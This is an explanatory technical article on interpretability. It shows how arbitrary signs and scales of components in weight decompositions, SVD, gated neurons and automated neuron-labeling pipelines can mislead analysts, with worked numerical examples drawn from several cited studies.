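The absolute value of the activation is the length of the contribution. The activation's sign has no meaning in isolation, but Bushnaq and colleagues note in their prompt for automatic labeling that relative signs within a subcomponent are meaningful.

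They leave out ‖U‖ when they draw attribution graphs, which trace how subcomponents influence each other on a prompt. The strength of an edge is

(derivative of the target's V · x with respect to the source's) × (source's V · x) × (source's causal importance)

If the source's V · x becomes ten times as large, the derivative becomes a tenth as large, so the source's factor cancels, including its sign, but the target's factor remains. An edge into a token's logit avoids this problem because a logit has no free factor. On "The princess lost her crown", the strongest edge into the "her" logit comes from a subcomponent of the last attention layer. Ablating that subcomponent changes the model's top prediction to "his", which agrees with the edge's positive sign.

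An edge between two subcomponents is harder to interpret. A positive edge means the source raises the target's V · x, which strengthens the target if V · x is positive and weakens it if V · x is negative. In a graph for closing an angle bracket, Bushnaq and colleagues take high positive attributions into a query subcomponent as a sign that earlier subcomponents help trigger it. Under the formula above, this holds only if the query subcomponent's V · x is positive on that token.

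When they sum attributions over a dataset, they divide by the target's typical activation, which removes the target's scale. They also compute a version that uses the absolute value of the target's activation, so that influences of opposite sign don't cancel. Flipping the target's sign also leaves this version unchanged. A positive result means that the source tends to push the target further from zero, whether the target is positive or negative.

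### Why query-key interactions need a sign

VPD splits both the query matrix and the key matrix of an attention layer into subcomponents, so the score that determines how much one token attends to another is a sum over pairs. If x is the vector at the token doing the attending and y the vector at the token it may attend to, one pair contributes

(V_Q · x) × (U_Q · R U_K) × (V_K · y)

R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the tokens, which is how this model encodes position. The U vectors here contain only the entries for the head in question.

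The middle factor could summarize how a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent interact, because it doesn't depend on the text, but it changes with both free factors. Multiplying U_Q by 10 and dividing V_Q by 10 makes it ten times as large without changing any attention score. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore multiply it by ‖V_Q‖ and ‖V_K‖, which shrink when the U vectors grow.

The signs remain. Suppose V_Q · x = −3, V_K · y = 2 and the middle factor is −0.5. The pair contributes

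(−3) × (−0.5) × 2 = +3

so it raises attention. An analyst who saw only the −0.5 would conclude the opposite. Flipping the query subcomponent gives 3 × 0.5 × 2, which is again +3, but now the middle factor has the right sign by luck.

No calculation on the U vectors alone can settle this. Bushnaq and colleagues write that they "cheat slightly" by importing one number from the data, the sign of the average V · x over tokens on which the subcomponent is causally important. With s_Q and s_K for these signs, their static interaction strength is

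s_Q s_K ‖V_Q‖ ‖V_K‖ (U_Q · R U_K)

Flipping a query subcomponent now reverses both s_Q and U_Q, so the result stays the same. In the example, s_Q is −1 and s_K is +1 if the two tokens are typical, so the strength is correctly positive. Restricting the average to causally important tokens makes sense because a read direction has small, irrelevant dot products with many other tokens.

The corrected measure helped them find how the second layer (layer 1 in their notation, which numbers layers and heads from zero) attends to recent tokens. Query subcomponent 316 is causally important on 96.7% of tokens, and key subcomponent 329 on 99.8%. Their interaction is strongly positive at short distances and weak or negative further back. A sign flip reverses the values at all distances together, so without the correction the curve would have had the same shape but could just as well have come out upside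 down, as if the model avoided recent tokens. Ablating query subcomponent 316 independently confirmed the sign, because it greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them.

Even after this correction, one sign can't describe a subcomponent whose important activations fall on both sides of zero. The scale is also imperfect, because ‖V‖ is the largest value that V · x can take for an input of length 1, and the typical value may be much smaller. To compare heads, Bushnaq and colleagues subtract each head's average strength and divide by its standard deviation, which changes what the sign means. In a head with an average of −3, a pair with a strength of −1 gets a positive standardized value even though it typically lowers the attention score.

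On a specific input, the full three-part product needs no correction, because all the free factors cancel. The product also helps explain when query subcomponent 308 matters. This subcomponent has a large positive activation on most forms of "to be" and similar verbs, but it is usually causally important only when a word such as "it" or "there" comes before the verb, and typically not after "she". This is because the query affects attention only through a matching key, and the two keys it interacts with most respond to "it" and to "there".

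The network also has an arbitrary scale, separate from the decomposition's. Multiplying one head's query weights by a factor and dividing its key weights by the same factor leaves the attention scores and interaction strengths unchanged, but it changes the length of the head's part of every U_Q. Bushnaq and colleagues use these lengths to see which heads a subcomponent occupies. The finding that most query and key subcomponents have nonzero weights in all heads holds under this rescaling, but which head has the largest weights can change. They treat the lengths as indirect evidence and rely on interactions and ablations for their main conclusions.

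### The emoticon edit

A mistaken sign does more harm when someone edits the model. Bushnaq and colleagues wanted to turn every emoticon into a surprised face by making the model predict "o" after the first character, as in ":o". They couldn't make it predict "o" after every colon, because most colons aren't part of emoticons. In the third layer's MLP, they found six subcomponents of the output matrix that activate on the first characters of emoticons and hardly at all elsewhere, including on the same characters in other contexts. They chose one of them, 2.mlp.down:2359.

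The plan was to keep its read direction, which already detects emoticons, and replace its write direction. Let d be the unembedding direction of "o", scaled to length 1. The obvious choice for the new write direction is αd, where α is a positive number that sets the strength. They used −αd instead:

M′ = M − (U + αd)Vᵀ

This replaces UVᵀ in the matrix with −αdVᵀ. V · x is negative on the tokens where this subcomponent fires, so the minus sign makes the edit add a positive multiple of d to the residual stream.

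Suppose, for example, that V · x = −2 on the colon of an emoticon, α = 3, and the unembedding vector of "o" has length 1. The edited subcomponent contributes (−2) × (−3d) = 6d, which directly raises the "o" logit by 6 compared with a subcomponent that writes nothing. If the other logits stayed the same, the odds of "o" would rise about 400-fold. If the new write direction were +3d, the logit would drop by 6 and the odds would fall by the same factor.

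| V · x on the emoticon | New write direction | Direct effect on the "o" logit |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −3d | +6 |
| −2 | +3d | −6 |
| +2 (after flipping U and V) | +3d | +6 |
| +2 (after flipping U and V) | −3d | −6 |

Another training run could have returned the flipped version, and the correct edit would then have been +3d. Anyone editing such a model therefore has to check the sign of V · x on the target tokens. The study's figure captions describe the edit as adding the "o" vector to U, but with a negative V · x that would lower the logit, so the formula is the one to use.

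The strength α has a similar problem with scale. If U had been twice as long and V half as long, V · x would have been −1, and the same α would have raised the logit by only 3. The product α‖V‖ doesn't depend on this choice, so it is the better number to report.

The edit worked in the intended direction, but ordinary training did better when it had enough examples. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained low-rank adapters (LoRAs), small additions to the same weight matrix, to predict "o" after the start of an emoticon while changing other predictions as little as possible. Adapters trained on ten examples disturbed the 20 tokens on either side of the emoticon less than the manual edit did, but disturbed the rest of the data more. With 947 examples, they disturbed both less than the edit did. Bushnaq and colleagues call the test preliminary and say they picked a favorable case. Another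 layer lies between the edited matrix and the output, so the direct effect on the logit is only part of the total effect.

### Singular vectors and the tokens at either end

The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into rank-one pieces without any training:

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The u vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and the same is true of the v vectors. The singular values σ are never negative and usually appear in decreasing order. Bushnaq and colleagues compare VPD to this decomposition, but note that VPD can use more pieces than the rank of the matrix and accounts for effects on later layers.

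Unit length fixes the scale of the singular vectors but not their sign, because (−u)(−v)ᵀ = uvᵀ. The two vectors can flip only together, since flipping one would negate the component σuvᵀ, and σ can't become negative to compensate. Because Mv = σu, choosing v also determines u.

Calculating the u and v vectors separately, as eigenvectors of MMᵀ and MᵀM, can easily break the pairing. The signs from the two calculations would be independent, so about half the pieces would have the wrong sign. Computing u as Mv/σ avoids this. When two singular values are equal, their v vectors can be rotated within the plane they span. The u vectors must then rotate in the same way, which this formula ensures.

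To find out what a singular vector pair does, an analyst can compare its two ends with the model's vocabulary. Consider the matrix that determines what an attention head copies from one token to another. Dot products between v and the tokens' embedding vectors suggest which tokens activate the piece. Dot products between u and the unembedding directions suggest which tokens it promotes. If the head attends fully to token s, the piece's direct effect on the logit of token t is roughly

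σ × (v · embedding of s) × (u · unembedding of t)

Suppose σ = 10, the dot product for "princess" is −0.6, and the one for "her" is −0.5. The effect is 10 × (−0.6) × (−0.5) = +3, so attending to "princess" promotes "her". Both words are at the bottom of their lists, so someone who printed only the top tokens would miss the connection, and someone who looked only at u might conclude that the piece suppresses "her". The lists have to be read together, because attending to a token at one end of its list promotes tokens at the same end of the other list and suppresses tokens at the opposite end. Flipping both signs reverses both lists but doesn't change these relations.

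This method works best near the start and end of a network, because the vector that reaches a later layer may no longer resemble the token's embedding. In the graph for "The princess lost her crown", information about gender passes through two subcomponents of the first MLP before the last attention layer uses it. A list of tokens close to v could easily fail to show that step.

Some comparisons avoid the sign problem by multiplying the matrix by its transpose. Bushnaq and colleagues test whether two heads read from similar parts of the residual stream by comparing the matrices MᵀM, in which every v appears twice and its sign cancels. They compare MMᵀ to test whether the heads write to similar parts. But M and −M give identical results on both tests, so two heads with exactly opposite effects would match perfectly. They also compare the matrices M directly, which would reveal the difference.

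### Mixing inside a component

A mechanism may need more than one rank-one subcomponent, and these subcomponents can then be mixed without changing their sum. If the columns of U are the write directions of r subcomponents of the same matrix, and the columns of V are their read directions, the whole component is UVᵀ. Replacing U with US and Vᵀ with S⁻¹Vᵀ, for any invertible r-by-r matrix S, leaves this product unchanged but can change every subcomponent. SVD resolves the ambiguity by requiring perpendicular directions, which is mathematically convenient, but the directions the network uses need not be perpendicular. VPD relies on the masks to resolve it instead.

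Let D be the diagonal matrix of the r masks. Masking the original pieces gives UDVᵀ, and masking the remixed ones gives USDS⁻¹Vᵀ. If all the masks share one value m, then SDS⁻¹ is m times the identity matrix, so both products equal mUVᵀ and the two sets of pieces can't be told apart. If the masks all differ and the pieces don't duplicate one another, SDS⁻¹ is diagonal only when S just reorders and rescales the pieces. Separate masks can therefore rule out mixing, but only on inputs where the masks are free to differ.

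A two-by-two identity matrix, which passes its input through unchanged, can be split into rank-one components along the coordinate axes or along the diagonals (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. On the input (3, 0), the first axis component contributes (3, 0) and the second contributes nothing, so only the first is important. The diagonal components contribute (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5). Removing either would change the output, so both count as important.

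| Input | Pieces needed with the axes | Pieces needed with the diagonals |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| (3, 1) | 2 | 2 |

The penalty on causal importance favors components that the network can often do without, so the preferred decomposition depends on the data. If the first two inputs are common, the penalty favors the axes. If most inputs lie along the diagonals, it favors the diagonals. If nearly all inputs resemble the third, with both coordinates present in varying proportions, the penalty is the same either way and the components can again be mixed freely.

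Bushnaq and colleagues observed both outcomes in a single toy network, which used 50 neurons to compute a simple function of each of 100 input features. The input matrix split into 100 subcomponents, one per feature, since a feature's subcomponent matters only when that feature is present. The output matrix split into 50 subcomponents that were all important whichever feature was present. Bushnaq and colleagues note that these 50 "need not align with any particular basis" and look noisy as a result. An explanation of any one of them would describe an arbitrary mixture, a problem that describing the whole output matrix would avoid.

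The same reasoning applies to the clusters that Bushnaq and colleagues build from VPD's subcomponents. Their algorithm merges subcomponents that are often important together, and the masks do least to determine the individual directions of these subcomponents. Only subcomponents of the same matrix can mix, though. One cluster, which responds to left angle brackets, includes one subcomponent from the second attention layer's value matrix and two from the third's. The two from the third layer could mix with each other if they were always important together, but neither could mix with the one from the second layer.

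Bushnaq and colleagues point out that separate masks test a pair of subcomponents on a two-dimensional range of ablations, whereas a single rank-two component would be tested on only a one-dimensional range. The two-dimensional test is stricter than necessary if the pair is one mechanism, but the researchers don't know whether this causes problems in practice.

### Comparing decompositions

Free signs can also distort comparisons between training runs. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD from several random seeds, found the closest match for each vector in another run, and averaged the cosine similarities. The average was 0.48 for the U vectors and 0.52 for the V vectors. If they used signed cosines, flipped copies of a subcomponent would go unmatched.

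Paired sign flips and rescaling don't affect the cosine similarity between two rank-one matrices. It equals the product of the cosine for U and the cosine for V, so two minus signs cancel. The average similarity between seeds was only 0.28, well above the 0.01 for untrained subcomponents but far from 1, so arbitrary signs and scales can't account for most of the disagreement. Mixing within clusters doesn't seem to either, because comparing whole clusters raised the average only to 0.32. However, the clusters may differ between runs, and the clustering was not carefully tuned.

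Signs matter more for one of the comparisons with transcoders, sparse networks that imitate an MLP layer and whose latents have fixed signs. The comparison tested whether a larger dictionary splits one component into several, by counting components with more than one match in a dictionary eight times the size. A match required a cosine similarity above 0.5 between write directions. For one kind of transcoder, 57.0% of components had more than one match, compared with 2.7% for VPD. But if VPD's signs are random and the cosines are signed, a subcomponent with two true matches would show both only a quarter of the time. Multiplying 2.7% by four to correct for this gives only about 11%, so the difference is too large for signs to explain. The number of live subcomponents, which doesn't depend on signs, also suggests that VPD splits components less. It stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 as the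 number available grew eightfold.

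## When positive and negative values mean different things

Suppose a component has a coefficient of −4 on a sentence about yesterday and +3 on a sentence about tomorrow. Flipping the component changes the coefficients to +4 and −3, but the two sentences are still on opposite sides of zero. Whether two inputs have the same sign or opposite signs on a component is therefore a fact, even though the sign of a single coefficient may be arbitrary.

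If a(x) and a(y) are a component's coefficients on two inputs, flipping the component's sign leaves their product unchanged, because (−a(x))(−a(y)) = a(x)a(y). The product is negative exactly when the two inputs have coefficients of opposite sign.

### The relative-sign test

We can test a statement about a component by flipping the component's sign everywhere it appears, including in any bias or threshold, and checking whether the statement is still true. In the example, if the write direction has a dot product of 0.5 with the unembedding direction of "will", the flip changes it to −0.5.

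| Statement | After the flip | Survives? |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence about yesterday has a negative coefficient | Its coefficient is positive | no |
| The write direction points toward "will" | It points away from "will" | no |
| The two sentences are on opposite sides of zero | They still are | yes |
| The component raises the "will" logit by 1.5 on the sentence about tomorrow | (−3) × (−0.5) = 1.5 | yes |

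A statement that holds under either choice of sign can still depend on where zero is. PCA subtracts the average activation first, so "opposite sides of zero" means "opposite sides of the average". Adding 6 to both coefficients in the example would give 2 and 9, which have the same sign, though their difference would still be 7. If nobody has subtracted an average, zero has a more definite meaning, because a component with a coefficient of zero contributes nothing.

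### Which signs the network itself fixes

A network's own neurons also have read and write directions, with an activation function in between. Whether a neuron's sign is arbitrary depends on that function.

A ReLU neuron with pre-activation u contributes ReLU(u)w. Flipping its read and write directions produces a different neuron, just as it does for a latent in a standard sparse autoencoder. GELU is a smoother function that many language models use instead:

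GELU(u) = uΦ(u)

GELU(u) = uΦ(u), where Φ(u) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is less than u. Flipping the input and output directions of a GELU neuron changes its contribution from GELU(u)w to (u − GELU(u))w, so its sign isn't arbitrary either. But GELU still produces small outputs for negative inputs. As u decreases from zero, the output falls to about −0.17 at u = −0.75 and then climbs back toward zero, reaching about −0.004 at u = −3.

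Many recent models use gated neurons, which have two read directions. The SwiGLU version contributes

Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x) × w_out

where Swish(u) = u/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) has a similar shape to GELU. Other names for w_in and w_out are the up-projection and down-projection vectors. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that flipping these two together leaves the neuron's behavior unchanged. Flipping the gate vector does change it, whichever other vector one flips to compensate, because Swish(−u) is not −Swish(u).

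A bilinear neuron multiplies the two dot products without the Swish function, so flipping the signs of any two of its three vectors leaves its output unchanged. The following table shows a numerical check of each case, where w is the original write direction.

| Neuron | Vectors flipped | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, u = 2 | read and write | 2w | 0 |
| GELU, u = 2 | read and write | 1.95w | 0.05w |
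| SwiGLU, w_gate · x = 2 and w_in · x = 3 | w_in and w_out | 5.28w | 5.28w |
| SwiGLU, same input | w_gate and w_out | 5.28w | 0.72w |
| Bilinear, dot products of 2 and 3 | any two | 6w | 6w |

A whole bilinear layer has a natural decomposition of its own. Choose an output direction d, such as a token's unembedding direction. The layer's output along d is xᵀQx for some symmetric matrix Q, and the eigenvectors of Q split it into

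λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

The term squares v · x, so the eigenvector's sign is arbitrary. The eigenvalue's sign matters because it determines whether the term raises or lowers the output along d. With λ = −2 and v · x = 3, the term is −2 × 3² = −18. Replacing v with −v gives −2 × (−3)² = −18 again, but replacing λ with +2 gives +18.

Relative signs matter less here than in a linear component. Two inputs with v · x = 3 and v · x = −3 are on opposite sides whichever sign v is given, but the term has the same value on both. It would therefore be wrong to describe the two ends of v as having opposite effects.

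An activation function that fixes a neuron's sign doesn't fix the signs of the components that feed the neuron. As with the "Paris" logit, a flipped component still changes the neuron's pre-activation by the same amount.

### Gated neurons that work in both directions

Flipping the signs of both w_in and w_out reverses the sign of each one's cosine similarity with w_gate, but doesn't change their cosine similarity with each other. When classifying neurons, Gerstner and Schütze therefore keep the sign of the cosine between w_in and w_out and ignore the sign of the cosine between w_gate and w_out. A neuron tends to strengthen what it reads if w_in and w_out point in similar directions, and to weaken what it reads if they point in opposite directions. In all 12 models they examined, the median cosine between w_in and w_out was positive in the early-middle layers and negative near the end. The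 arbitrary choice of signs can't have produced this pattern, since flipping both vectors in any number of neurons would leave it unchanged.

They also examined a few neurons in OLMo-7B, including one in layer 30 that promotes "when" if its activation is negative. This happens when the model already expects words related to time. If no such words are likely, the activation can be positive, and the neuron suppresses "when". Another copy of the same network could have these signs reversed, but the neuron would still promote "when" in the first context and suppress it in the second.

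A neuron in layer 31 usually suppresses "again". It often has strong positive activations on punctuation before words such as "meanwhile" or "instead". But on the token "once", where "again" is a plausible next word, the gate's dot product is slightly negative. Swish keeps negative inputs negative (−1 becomes −0.27), so the neuron's contribution changes sign and promotes "again". With a ReLU gate, the neuron would contribute nothing.

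Gerstner and Schütze chose these neurons from the last few layers because they expected them to be interpretable, and they present their readings as possible explanations. The examples show that a gated neuron can use both signs, but they don't show how often neurons do so in a way that people can describe.

### Negative pre-activations and grammar

Because a flip can't reverse the gate's sign, one can meaningfully ask whether its negative side does anything. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, tested this by replacing negative pre-activations with zero while leaving positive ones alone:

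a′ = max(a, 0)

They did this only to neurons whose pre-activations had an unusual distribution. They rescaled each neuron's values to mean 0 and variance 1, then used the Wasserstein distance to measure how far the distribution was from a Gaussian. The neurons with the largest distances also tend to separate inputs that are otherwise similar.

Changing the top 1% of these neurons in each layer damaged the models' grammar. The two tests in the table, TSE and BLiMP, consist of pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical. The score is the percentage of pairs where the model gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

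| Model | TSE before | TSE, top 1% | TSE, control | BLiMP before | BLiMP, top 1% | BLiMP, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 |

The control zeroed the negative pre-activations of the most Gaussian neurons. It took between 20% and 50% of the neurons in each layer to worsen general text prediction by the same amount. Zeroing a random 1% lowered the scores by at most 0.3 points.

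Kong and colleagues argue that these few neurons use negative values for syntax in particular. The Llama results support this well. On eight tests of other abilities, zeroing the top 1% lowered Llama's average score by about 4 points, while the control lowered it by about 11. The Qwen results support it less clearly, because Qwen's grammar scores fell much less and zeroing the top 1% did more harm than the control on four of the eight other tests.

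In a further experiment, reversing the sign of the negative outputs in the top 2% of neurons, while keeping their size, raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 6.50 to 2,277. Kong and colleagues conclude that the sign carries essential information. Part of the damage probably comes from the size of the change, since turning −0.2 into +0.2 changes an output twice as much as setting it to zero. Zeroing the positive outputs of the same neurons did more damage than zeroing the negative ones, so the positive outputs carry more of the information.

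These negative values don't seem to represent the opposite of what the positive ones represent. Kong and colleagues listed the ten pairs of tokens that one neuron in Pythia 1.4B separated most sharply relative to the similarity of their inputs. Most of the tokens were grammatical words, such as "for" and "the". In eight pairs, both tokens had negative pre-activations, but one was much further below zero than the other. GELU preserves some of that difference because it maps very negative values almost to zero and less negative ones to small negative outputs. Describing such a neuron as "positive for one thing, negative for another" would miss the distinction it makes between negative values, even though its sign is fixed.

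In Llama, grammatical damage was also greater in layers with more of these negative pairs. As Kong and colleagues acknowledge, this correlation is weak evidence, because setting negative values to zero erases the difference within a negative pair by construction.

### Images that inhibit a feature

In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) studied InceptionV1, an image classifier whose ReLU neurons set negative values to zero. They compared the images that gave each feature its highest and lowest values before that step. In the first layer, the lowest-scoring images looked like the highest-scoring ones with their colors reversed. For example, a feature that preferred orange above black had its lowest values on black above orange. In late layers, the two sets of images seemed unrelated.

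They then tested whether people could guess what the opposite of a feature would look like. Each of 48 participants saw six images that strongly excited a feature, then had to pick another exciting image and the most inhibiting one from a set of nine. The test covered 15 features from each of three layers. People picked the exciting image well in every layer, but they were significantly better at finding the inhibiting image in the first layer than in the middle or late layer.

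Negative weights are still useful in such a network. Hamblin and colleagues give the example of a banana feature that shouldn't activate on a duck's bill. If the bill's yellow curve adds 5 to the pre-activation and the duck's eye subtracts 6, the total is −1 and ReLU outputs zero. A total of −20 would also give zero, so nothing in training pushed the image with the most negative total to be a meaningful opposite of a banana.

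This explanation fits individual neurons better than the features in the experiment, which were directions combining many neurons. ReLU doesn't discard the negative side of such a direction as a whole. There are also exceptions beyond the first layer, such as a well-studied curve detector in the middle of the network that has its lowest values on curves with the opposite orientation.

Hamblin and colleagues recommend looking at images that excite and inhibit a feature at the same time, because these can show what the inhibition prevents. But they found in toy networks that unrelated features sharing the same neurons can also produce this pattern, so an explainer could mistake interference for a purposeful contrast.

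### Reading features from the signs of single dimensions

Each of the residual stream's own coordinates has a sign on every token. In *Bag of Dims*, Nalagatla proposes reading features directly from these signs, without training an autoencoder. On this view, a coordinate's sign encodes the content and its magnitude encodes the confidence.

The method runs every token in the vocabulary through the model on its own and records which coordinates are positive. For a category such as animals, it takes 50 example tokens and scores each coordinate by

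max[(1 + p − q)/2, (1 − p + q)/2]

where p is the fraction of the category's tokens with a positive value and q is the fraction for the whole vocabulary. If p = 0.9 and q = 0.4, the score is 0.75. Reversing the coordinate's sign gives p = 0.1 and q = 0.6, and the score is still 0.75. The method keeps the coordinates that score at least 0.75, notes the sign that each usually has for the category, and classifies a new token by counting how many signs match.

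Nalagatla tested 175 categories on four language models. The average AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member of a category scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, was between 0.975 and 0.993. That is impressive for a method without training, but with an AUC of 0.98 and a vocabulary of 248,000 tokens, about 5,000 non-members would still score above a typical member.

These signs can be informative even though another training run could have reversed them. Suppose a model with RMSNorm, which all four language models use, is trained twice from the same initial weights, except that every weight that writes to or reads from coordinate 47 has the opposite sign in the second run. The two networks initially compute the same function, and their gradients differ only in sign on those weights. The Adam optimizer divides each update by a running measure of the gradient's size, which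 doesn't depend on its sign, so the updates also differ only in sign on those weights. The networks therefore stay identical except for those signs throughout training. Initial weights usually come from a distribution symmetric around zero, so the two starting points are equally likely.

| Value of coordinate 47 | First run | Mirrored run |
|---|---|---|
| "cat" | +2 | −2 |
| "dog" | +3 | −3 |
| "Tuesday" | −1 | +1 |

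"Cat" and "dog" have the same sign on coordinate 47 in both runs, and "Tuesday" has a different sign from them in both. The method works because it learns the usual sign for animals from the same model it then searches for animals. A list of signs from the first run would give the wrong sign for coordinate 47 in the second. If the runs had unrelated starting points, coordinate 47 might have nothing to do with animals in one of them. Even within one model, Nalagatla found that the coordinates for a category at one layer overlapped with those at another only about as much as expected by chance.

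The location of zero also matters here. To find features without labeled examples, Nalagatla had to measure each coordinate's sign relative to that coordinate's average over the vocabulary, because coordinates that were positive or negative for nearly every token otherwise dominated the comparison.

In another test, Nalagatla replaced every coordinate of the final activation vector with its sign, +1 or −1, before converting the vector to logits. The target token stayed among the top five on 60% to 93% of 200 prompts, compared with 100% for the full vector. The signs therefore retain much of the information, but this doesn't show that the model's own coordinates are special. A vector with roughly Gaussian coordinates has a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with its sign pattern, and the same would be true after a random rotation.

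Nalagatla also reversed the signs that belonged to a category while the model was running. Unlike a gauge flip, this changes the activations without changing the weights applied to them, so it can alter the output. The logits of the category's tokens fell by 5 to 24, depending on the model and category, while reversing the same number of random coordinates had almost no effect. Nalagatla takes this as evidence that sign matters rather than magnitude, because forcing the same coordinates to their expected signs did nothing. But most of them already had those signs, so forcing them hardly changed the activations. The drop in logits fits equally well with an ordinary direction for the category, since reversing several hundred of its coordinates is a large step backward along it.

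### Opposites, unrelated roles and noise

A component with both positive and negative coefficients may represent a real opposition, such as past and future. It may instead have two unrelated roles that happen to use opposite signs, or one role plus some noise on the other side of zero. Flipping the component's sign can't turn any of these cases into another, so the difference between them doesn't depend on the arbitrary choice of sign.

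The component's direct effects on logits don't help to tell them apart. A linear component adds a multiple of w on one side and subtracts it on the other, whatever its inputs mean. Two experiments are more useful. One is to change a single aspect of the input and see whether the coefficient crosses zero. The other is to ablate the component separately on positive and negative inputs. Here is what one would expect if sentences about the past have positive coefficients:

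| Component | Change "yesterday" to "tomorrow" | Ablate on positive inputs | Ablate on negative inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past versus future | coefficient becomes negative | output changes | output changes |
| Past, and closing brackets | coefficient falls to about zero | output changes | output changes |
| Past, plus noise | coefficient falls to about zero | output changes | little or no change |

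Real cases can be harder to classify. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) describes a gated neuron with an activation of +2.76 on code containing minus signs and comparisons, and +2.74 on a sentence about subtracting numbers. Its activation is −3.49 on a phrase ending "for many years" and −4.53 on a sentence beginning "Still, it wasn't until 1817". The neuron seems to have two unrelated roles, with positive activations for negation and polarity and negative activations for time. But "wasn't" is itself a negation, so it is worth checking whether the activation stays negative when the sentence says "it was in 1817" instead.

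### How a frequency penalty separates two roles

In some of their weight decompositions, Bushnaq and colleagues found subcomponents with two unrelated roles. Such a subcomponent took part in one computation when its read direction had a strong positive dot product with the input, and in another when the dot product was strongly negative. They call this "bisemanticity", and it was one reason they added a term to their training loss.

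The problem arises because two rank-one matrices can add up to another rank-one matrix. If two mechanisms share a write direction U, then

UV₁ᵀ + UV₂ᵀ = U(V₁ + V₂)ᵀ

Let V₁ = (1, 0) and V₂ = (0, 1), and suppose one mechanism is needed on the input (3, 0) and the other on (0, −2). The merged subcomponent has the read direction (1, 1), so its dot products with the two inputs are 3 and −2. It looks like a component with two opposite ends, although the mechanisms are unrelated.

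The basic penalty on causal importance doesn't discourage merging two mechanisms into one subcomponent. Suppose each mechanism is needed on 100 tokens in a batch, the two sets of tokens don't overlap, and every causal importance g is either 0 or 1. A merged subcomponent is important on 200 tokens, and two separate ones are important on 100 each, so the total is 200 either way.

The frequency penalty charges more per token for subcomponents that are important more often. Apart from a constant factor, each subcomponent adds

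S × log₂(1 + S)

where S is the sum of gᵖ over all tokens in the batch, for a positive exponent p. With importances of 0 and 1, S is simply the number of tokens on which the subcomponent is important.

| | Basic penalty | Frequency penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One merged subcomponent | 200 | 200 × log₂ 201 ≈ 1,530 |
| Two separate subcomponents | 100 + 100 = 200 | 2 × 100 × log₂ 101 ≈ 1,332 |

Splitting lowers the frequency penalty by 13%. The incentive to split is weaker if one role is rare. With 190 tokens for one role and 10 for the other, splitting lowers the penalty by only about 4%.

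The penalty usually can't split real opposites, even though it ignores the sign of the coefficient. If the past lies at (3, 0) and the future at (−2, 0), any read direction that responds to one also responds to the other, with the opposite sign. Neither half of a split subcomponent could then be ablated on the future inputs without changing the output, unless it also did nothing on the past inputs. Splitting works in the earlier example only because (3, 0) and (0, −2) lie along different lines. It depends on this geometry rather than on what the inputs mean, so two unrelated roles that lie along exactly the same line would also stay together.

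Bushnaq and colleagues say the penalty worked well enough in practice, but they aren't confident that it is the best choice. They also describe a theoretical network in which a single rank-one matrix can combine eight mechanisms instead of two. If each mechanism were needed on a different set of 100 tokens, splitting them all would lower the frequency penalty by 31%. Without the split, at least four would share a sign, so describing the positive and negative sides separately would still mix several unrelated roles.

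## How explainers misread sign and scale

A decomposition can contain tens of thousands of components, too many for people to study individually, so researchers often have a language model describe them. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 do this for neurons in GPT-2, and later pipelines have largely followed the same steps. An arbitrary sign or scale can cause problems at most of these steps.

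### One component in a labeling pipeline

Suppose a component matters only on days of the week. Its coefficient is −6 on "Monday", −5 on "Tuesday" and −4 on "Friday". On other tokens it lies between 0 and +1, where it doesn't affect the model's output. The write direction has a dot product of −0.5 with the unembedding direction of "morning", so on "Monday" the component adds (−6) × (−0.5) = 3 to the "morning" logit. A good label would be "days of the week; promotes 'morning'".

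Researchers run the model over a large collection of text and record the component's coefficient on every token. They rank the excerpts, usually from the highest coefficient down, and keep the top ten or twenty. For this component, the top of the list is all noise, such as the word "of" at +1, and the days of the week come last. If training had given the component the opposite sign, the days would have come first. When a component's important coefficients all have the same sign, ranking by signed value fails if that sign is negative, which happens about half the time if training picks signs at random.

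The next step is to annotate the excerpts with numbers. As Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Bills and colleagues listed each token beside its activation, normalized to a scale from 0 to 10. A negative number has no place on that scale. One could replace negative values with zero, or stretch the whole range so that the lowest value becomes 0:

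| Token | Coefficient | Negatives set to 0 | Range stretched | Sign flipped, then negatives set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Monday" | −6 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| "Tuesday" | −5 | 0 | 1.4 | 8.3 |
| "Friday" | −4 | 0 | 2.9 | 6.7 |
| "of" | +1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Without the flip, both methods give the noise the maximum score of 10. Normalizing usefully removes the arbitrary scale, but it also hides that the noise never exceeded 1. This problem hardly mattered for the neurons in GPT-2, whose GELU outputs never fall far below zero, but it would matter for PCA, ICA or a weight decomposition.

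Many pipelines add tables of the tokens that the write direction points toward and away from. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing components, has such a table for a latent in GPT-2 Small. The table's highest values are 3.57 for "intr", 2.75 for "intrusion" and 2.34 for "intruder". The lowest are around −0.7, for unrelated tokens such as "Styles" and "Charity". The latent's coefficient can't be negative, so the positive list contains the tokens it promotes. For the days-of-the-week component, "morning" would be on the negative list, even though the component promotes it. The values also depend on the write direction's length, which may be arbitrary.

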